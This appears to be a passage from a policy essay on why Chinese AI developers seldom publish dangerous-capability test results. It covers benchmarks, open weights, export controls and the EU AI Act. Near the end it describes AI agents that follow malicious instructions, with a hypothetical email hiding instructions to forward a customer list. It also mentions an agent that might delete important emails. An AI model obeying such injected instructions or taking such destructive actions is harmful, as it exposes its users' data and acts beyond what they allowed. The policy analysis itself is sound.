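That changed in 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when Zhipu released it in June, and GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, on ExploitBench, it completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed people in April, did so in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

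Zhipu was evidently willing to advertise GLM-5.2's skill at finding bugs before it documented the risk. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that the company claimed the model matched Mythos on several bug-finding benchmarks, but CAISI found that Zhipu had published no results on the model's cyber capabilities.

The explanation is flawed even for weaker models, because a developer can't know that its model is weak without testing it. A low score is also useful to publish, as OpenAI's gpt-oss results were. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank that regards Chinese AI as a serious security threat, argues for judging models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones.

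### Tests that stay inside the company

DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability by 2025. Zhang and colleagues take this from a South China Morning Post article that relied on an unnamed source, and note that DeepSeek did not disclose the evaluations.

The evidence on Zhipu is more direct because it comes from the company itself. Zhipu announced safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 but is not known to have published the results of either. The best evidence of what Chinese developers know would come from current or former employees describing unpublished tests under their own names, but none seems to have done so.

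It is unclear how common unpublished internal testing is. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The other ten may have run many tests or none, and customers could not have known which. Internal testing also doesn't explain why a company would withhold its results.

### Staff, speed and competition

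Chinese developers release models quickly. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2. In the weeks around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new models, which CNAS describes as priced to undercut American competitors. The American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard doubted that its stricter parts could be enforced, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry.

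The competition is well documented, but there is little public evidence of how it affects safety testing. There are no reliable public figures for how many people work on dangerous capabilities at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, so blaming small safety teams is a guess. SecureWorld reported that Zhipu's market value passed $128 billion after GLM-5.2 came out, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole problem.

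Time is not much of an obstacle to basic testing either. Outside testers produced preliminary findings on both GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3 within a week. But longer studies, such as trials in which people attempt a laboratory task with a model's help, would be hard to fit between releases two months apart.

A shortage of specialists could partly explain why hacking scores came first. DeepSeek and Zhipu could run public hacking benchmarks with the engineers and computers they already had, since a program can check whether an exploit works, whereas a good biology test needs working biologists. But there are also public question sets on biology, and running one would take little more effort than the science benchmarks that Chinese developers already report.

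### Fear of helping attackers or inviting sanctions

A developer might worry that a published result would help criminals. That can justify withholding some details, but not the name of the test or the overall score, especially for an open-weight model, which an attacker can download and try.

Sanctions are a more realistic worry. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions "of any kind" since 2024, which is true only if export restrictions don't count. But the department said it listed Zhipu for its role in China's military modernisation, and published test scores are not known to have influenced the decision.

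Governments have since shown that they will restrict a model because of its hacking ability. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then later lifted the restrictions (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). By July, Chinese officials were discussing their own export restrictions with AI companies. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from another American think tank, describes a government that wants to spread its open models around the world but worries about what the stronger ones can do. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the officials also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under China's national security law. That prospect might well lead a cautious company lawyer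 to cut technical detail from a report.

The companies didn't disclose less after those talks, at least about hacking. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all published scores on it within four months. If fear of either government had been the main reason for their silence, we would expect them to have disclosed less.

Developers may have less reason to publish biology results than hacking results. A high hacking score helps to sell a model, which can outweigh the political risk, but a high score on a weapons-related biology test would draw attention from the same officials and attract hardly any customers. This explanation fits what the companies did in 2026 better than the others do, but it is inferred from their behaviour, and no developer is known to have given it as a reason.

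### Whether open weights make reports unnecessary

DeepSeek argues that releasing weights lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews. On this view, a developer's report matters less for an open model than for a closed one. Anyone with enough computing power can test GLM-5.3, retrain it and check others' results, while people who use GPT-6.2 Astra have to trust OpenAI and the testers it chooses.

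This argument has considerable merit. A test that critics can repeat is better evidence than a company's account of its own product. Chinese developers have also exposed their models to hostile testing by American officials, which a company with something to hide might have avoided.

Outsiders can fully inspect a model only after its weights are released. If they then discover that it can guide a novice through making a toxin, the weights are already public. A developer that had found the same thing a month earlier could have kept them private. Inspection also can't show whether the developer had found the capability and released the model anyway.

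Outside testing can also be slow. By June 2026, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. CNAS reports that all three appeared weeks or months after the models did, and after the technical work was finished. It recommends publishing assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. That would still be too late to influence the decision to publish the weights, but it would help people decide whether to install the model.

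Those users can be harmed when developers don't disclose what their models can do. A CAISI evaluation from September 2025 found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. If a small company had given such an agent access to its email that summer, an attacker could have sent a message with hidden instructions to forward the customer list. The company would have had no warning from DeepSeek that its agent was unusually likely to obey. It could have run the test itself, but few small companies have the staff, and it makes little sense for thousands of users to repeat a test that the developer could run once.

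When developers publish little, foreign regulators also have to find out for themselves which models need attention, and they can miss one. Other developers lose early warnings. Zhipu and Moonshot described how hacking ability grew during later training, which gave every company using similar methods a reason to check for the same growth. Nobody could have learned about that growth from the finished weights alone.

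Open weights are therefore useful for checking a developer's report, but they are a poor substitute for it. The argument for relying on open weights doesn't apply to models such as Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba has kept closed.

### What could lead to more disclosure

Several laws and proposals could lead Chinese developers to test more. Most of them would send the results to a government office.

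| Pressure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would see the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August | Mainly the regulator |
| China's export controls on AI | Draft, with consultation closed on 15 November | Probably the ministries that grant licences |
| Dangerous capability tests in China's filing process | Academic proposal | The regulator |
| Customers | No general requirement known | The customer, or everyone if the developer publishes |

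**European law.** Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The 3% limit applies to companies with global turnover above €500 million.

The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which they can meet by following the EU's code of practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code requires a safety framework before a model goes on the market, with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has reached, so that the provider plans for them early. Providers also have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't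 signed it must show by other means that it meets the duties.

DeepSeek may already be responding to European rules. Its December policy came four months after the Commission gained its powers, uses the European term "systemic risk" and covers nearly the same four areas as the code. However, the policy also draws on the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers similar risks, and DeepSeek is not known to have mentioned Europe as a reason.

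The threat of losing the European market is stronger for companies that sell hosted services there, because if the Commission barred an open-weight model, the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

**Chinese export controls.** On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to EconoTimes, the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Chan reported that it could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

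The draft has large exceptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, a website or an app. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft would therefore most affect powerful models whose weights are not yet public, and dangerous capability tests are most useful before the weights are released.

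If the final rules keep the capability criterion, developers will have to test their models to know whether they need a licence. That could lead to more testing, but it could also discourage publication, because a company that announces a world-leading hacking score would give the ministries a reason to restrict its model. Reporting a middling score, or choosing an easy test and saying little about it, would be better for business.

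The draft hasn't stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation. A day after the consultation ended, Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The draft may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba could just as easily have wanted to sell access to its best model.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. Zhang and colleagues propose to build on this by adding two requirements to the filing process. Developers would have to maintain a frontier safety framework that sets several thresholds above the current model's abilities, with safeguards planned for each, and pass dangerous capability tests before launch. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a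 suite of tests that could be used.

Under such a rule, Zhipu would have had to decide before finishing GLM-5.3 what hacking score would trigger extra safeguards, and then report the model's actual score to the regulator. Its two-week delay would have followed from a plan that officials could check. But the rule would cover the riskiest releases only if the filing duty clearly applied to downloadable weights as well as to services.

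The proposal comes from researchers and has no official status, but it is fairly close to official thinking. TC260 had already named most of the relevant risks in 2024, and one of the paper's six contributors, Geng Hong of Fudan University, has the same name as one of the 2025 standard's drafters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on companies to audit themselves can lead to underreporting. Under their proposal, the public would see results only if the regulator chose to release them.

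Chinese regulators can move quickly when a problem is visible. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. By March, the authorities had restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and China's cyber emergency centre had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon would not be visible until somebody used it, so regulators would need tests to detect it.

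There is little evidence that customers are asking for dangerous capability results. GLM-5.3's model card has no safety section, but people still downloaded the model in large numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written for government offices, do not specify how to choose a model, but they urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. A few large buyers could therefore have a lot of influence. If a provincial government refused to install any model without published hacking and biology test results, the cities and counties below it would end up with tested models too, and developers would have a commercial reason to publish a biology score.
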